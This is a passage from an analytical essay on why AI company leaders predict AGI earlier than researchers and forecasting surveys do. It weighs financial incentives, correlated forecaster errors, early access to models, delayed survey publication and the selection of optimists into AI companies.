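One reply is that leaders have since called for slower development. In September 2026 Amodei argued that companies should slow down, and OpenAI paused training and shelved a release, which presumably cost it sales. But Anthropic was preparing to go public that autumn, and an industry-wide slowdown could protect the companies already in front. Kersting's version of the charge also counts such warnings as advertising, along with promises, so almost nothing a leader says could disprove it.

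Another reply is that some people who left the companies expect AGI just as soon. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI before publishing *AI 2027*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also a former OpenAI researcher (AI Prophecy Index, 2025), made the case for AGI within a few years in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A company salary can't explain what they say now. But they may have formed their views at OpenAI, former staff can keep shares, and both men have built their reputations by predicting AGI soon.

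Neither reply settles what motivates the leaders, because sincere and insincere leaders could have behaved in the same way. We have better evidence that people can predict an early date without a financial motive. Half of the people in the AI Digest survey expected HLMI by 2030, and the Metaculus crowd also gives 2030 for general AI. Few of these people have a company to finance. Hassabis's forecasts also suggest that financial motives don't fully explain the dates. His reasons to attract money and staff stayed roughly the same throughout 2025 and 2026, but his date moved several years later and then several years earlier.

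Financial interests could still shift what leaders say by a few years, for example by encouraging them to quote the early end of a range. Nobody can measure the effect without knowing what leaders say in private. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give a leader's forecast less weight, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

Outsiders who agree with company leaders may not have reached their dates independently. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes.

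Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of agreement. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent forecasters. If leaders, a forecasting website and a modelling group all expect AGI around 2030, their combined forecasts may therefore provide little more information than one of them alone.

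Sarma and colleagues give an example of how companies can influence the evidence others use. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The announcement raised the FrontierMath forecasts people were giving in the AI Digest survey at the time, though none of this shows that OpenAI cheated.

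Investment is another apparent sign of early AGI that is less independent of company forecasts than it looks. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms spending the most often make the boldest forecasts too, so the spending and the forecasts seem to confirm each other. A firm that thinks early AGI is unlikely may also spend heavily because it fears a rival will get there first. The money can speed up progress as well, so a forecast made as promotion could come true partly because investors believed it.

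RAND proposes making forecasting institutions independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That is difficult when companies hold the best data on how much AI speeds up their research. RAND itself used OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models to write most of its study's first draft, though the human authors checked the result. Academic work has shared funding too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model and paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues. The survey gave little support to the leaders' dates, so the funder evidently didn't determine the result.

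### Inside knowledge

Leaders see models before the public does. If that explains their early dates, they should have a better forecasting record than outsiders, and outsiders should move their forecasts towards the leaders' dates once the models are public.

Hassabis estimates that company insiders are a few months ahead of the public. If time horizons double every four months, someone six months ahead sees models with horizons 2.8 times as long as those of public models. But an outsider who extends the trend already expects those models, so seeing them early should hardly change when someone expects AGI.

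Early access matters more when it reveals a change in the pace of progress. If AGI is 16 years away at the old pace, it is 8 years away at twice that pace. METR reported in November 2026 that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, based on evidence from unreleased models. But the faster pace began around October 2025, so it can't explain the dates leaders gave that January. METR's finding is now public, so if inside knowledge explains much of the gap, LEAP's experts should give a considerably earlier date the next time they answer.

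Insiders' past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Anthropic greatly underestimated its own sales growth in early 2026, while Mark Zuckerberg overestimated how fast AI agents would improve, and Elon Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 was apparently too early. But a 2023 forecast by Amodei has held up well. He said that in two or three years a model might seem like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. No one has scored enough leaders' forecasts to compare them fairly with outsiders' forecasts.

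Outsiders have made large mistakes too. In 2022 experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A Google system did it in July 2025, after three years instead of the eight the experts had expected. If LEAP's experts are overestimating the wait for AGI by the same factor, the 24 years they expected in 2026 would become nine, and AGI would arrive in 2035. But people remember this miss because it was so large, and the milestone forecasts from 2016 were about right on average.

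People who work with AI every day can also misjudge it. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but company staff who judge progress by how much faster they feel could still make the same mistake.

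### Old answers and missing people

Survey results can be old by the time anyone reads them. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. In July 2025 Katja Grace wrote in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results "should be out soon", but they didn't appear for more than another year. Faster publication is possible, since Grace and colleagues released a preprint of the 2023 results within about three months.

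When Sarma and colleagues wrote their study in early 2026, the latest published date for HLMI was still 2047, from answers more than two years old. Respondents to the 2024 survey, which was still unpublished, had given 2042, so five years of the apparent gap between researchers and leaders came from using the older survey.

How out of date the newer estimate is depends on how quickly researchers are revising their forecasts. At the pace between the last two survey rounds, it would have moved to about 2034 by publication. At the slower average pace since 2016, it would have moved about four years earlier, to 2038.

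Delay could therefore explain four to eight years of the gap a reader of the latest survey sees in late 2026. It explains none of the earlier 13-year gap, because researchers and Hassabis made those forecasts a month apart. The LEAP results are another reason to doubt that old answers are the main problem. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the LEAP panel's answers in April and May 2026 and published them in June, and the experts' date was still 2050.

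The surveys may also miss staff at the leading companies, because those companies publish less research than they used to. Even under extreme assumptions, including them would make the AI Impacts date only two or three years earlier.

### Who joins and founds AI companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, told AFP that people who are very optimistic about present methods are "probably more likely to go and work at one of the companies" trying to make them succeed. Founding such a company takes even more conviction, so its leaders should have some of the shortest timelines. This would explain the different dates without anyone being dishonest or having secret information.

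Researchers disagree so widely that the whole gap could come from who starts AI companies and who gets quoted. Suppose that in December 2024 the typical researcher expected HLMI in 18 years and a quarter expected it within 9. If the expected waits follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 7% of researchers would expect HLMI within four years. In a survey of 1,580 people, that is more than 100. It takes only a handful of founders to start an AI industry, and journalists are more likely to quote people who expect AGI soon.

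The best test of this explanation is LEAP, a survey by Karger and colleagues that recruited industry professionals from organisations behind the most advanced models. Industry staff and computer scientists gave similar answers about AI progress, and differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. If optimism drew people into the industry at every level, ordinary staff should have predicted clearly faster progress than academics. Selection therefore seems to act mainly on leaders, if it acts at all.

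The same similarity is evidence against explaining early dates by share ownership or access to unreleased models. Many employees at leading companies have both, so if either were enough to produce an early date, it should have affected their answers too. But only 20 people on LEAP work for the five leading companies, and the comparison didn't include a question about when AGI will arrive. The industry sample of Karger and colleagues was also small, so both surveys could have missed a substantial difference between staff who build the strongest models and everyone else.

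Selection may also explain disagreements among forecasters who don't work for AI companies. In early 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a much higher chance by 2030 than superforecasters had given a few months before. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Samotsvety's members, unlike the superforecasters, are unusually interested in AI. People who find AI exciting may study it more and understand it better, or they may start out expecting more from it.

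Some well-known people don't fit the division between industry and academia. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both professors, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Gizmodo mentions them among people who think superintelligence is imminent, but someone could sign because they think it is dangerous, without expecting it soon. Hinton also worked at Google for a decade, so he isn't purely an academic.

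Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, has called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis", according to Gizmodo. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", but that is a view about what companies should build and doesn't imply that he expects AGI to arrive late.

Yann LeCun's date is earlier than his reputation suggests. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in October 2024, while he was still at Meta, that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. A decade from then is 2034, eight years before the date from the AI Impacts survey two months later.

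Selection can explain why the leaders have short timelines, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI bet on rapid progress when most researchers didn't, and AI has since improved enormously. They may have been insightful or just lucky. If AI had improved slowly after 2010, investors would probably have lost interest in both companies, and journalists would be asking other people for AGI forecasts.
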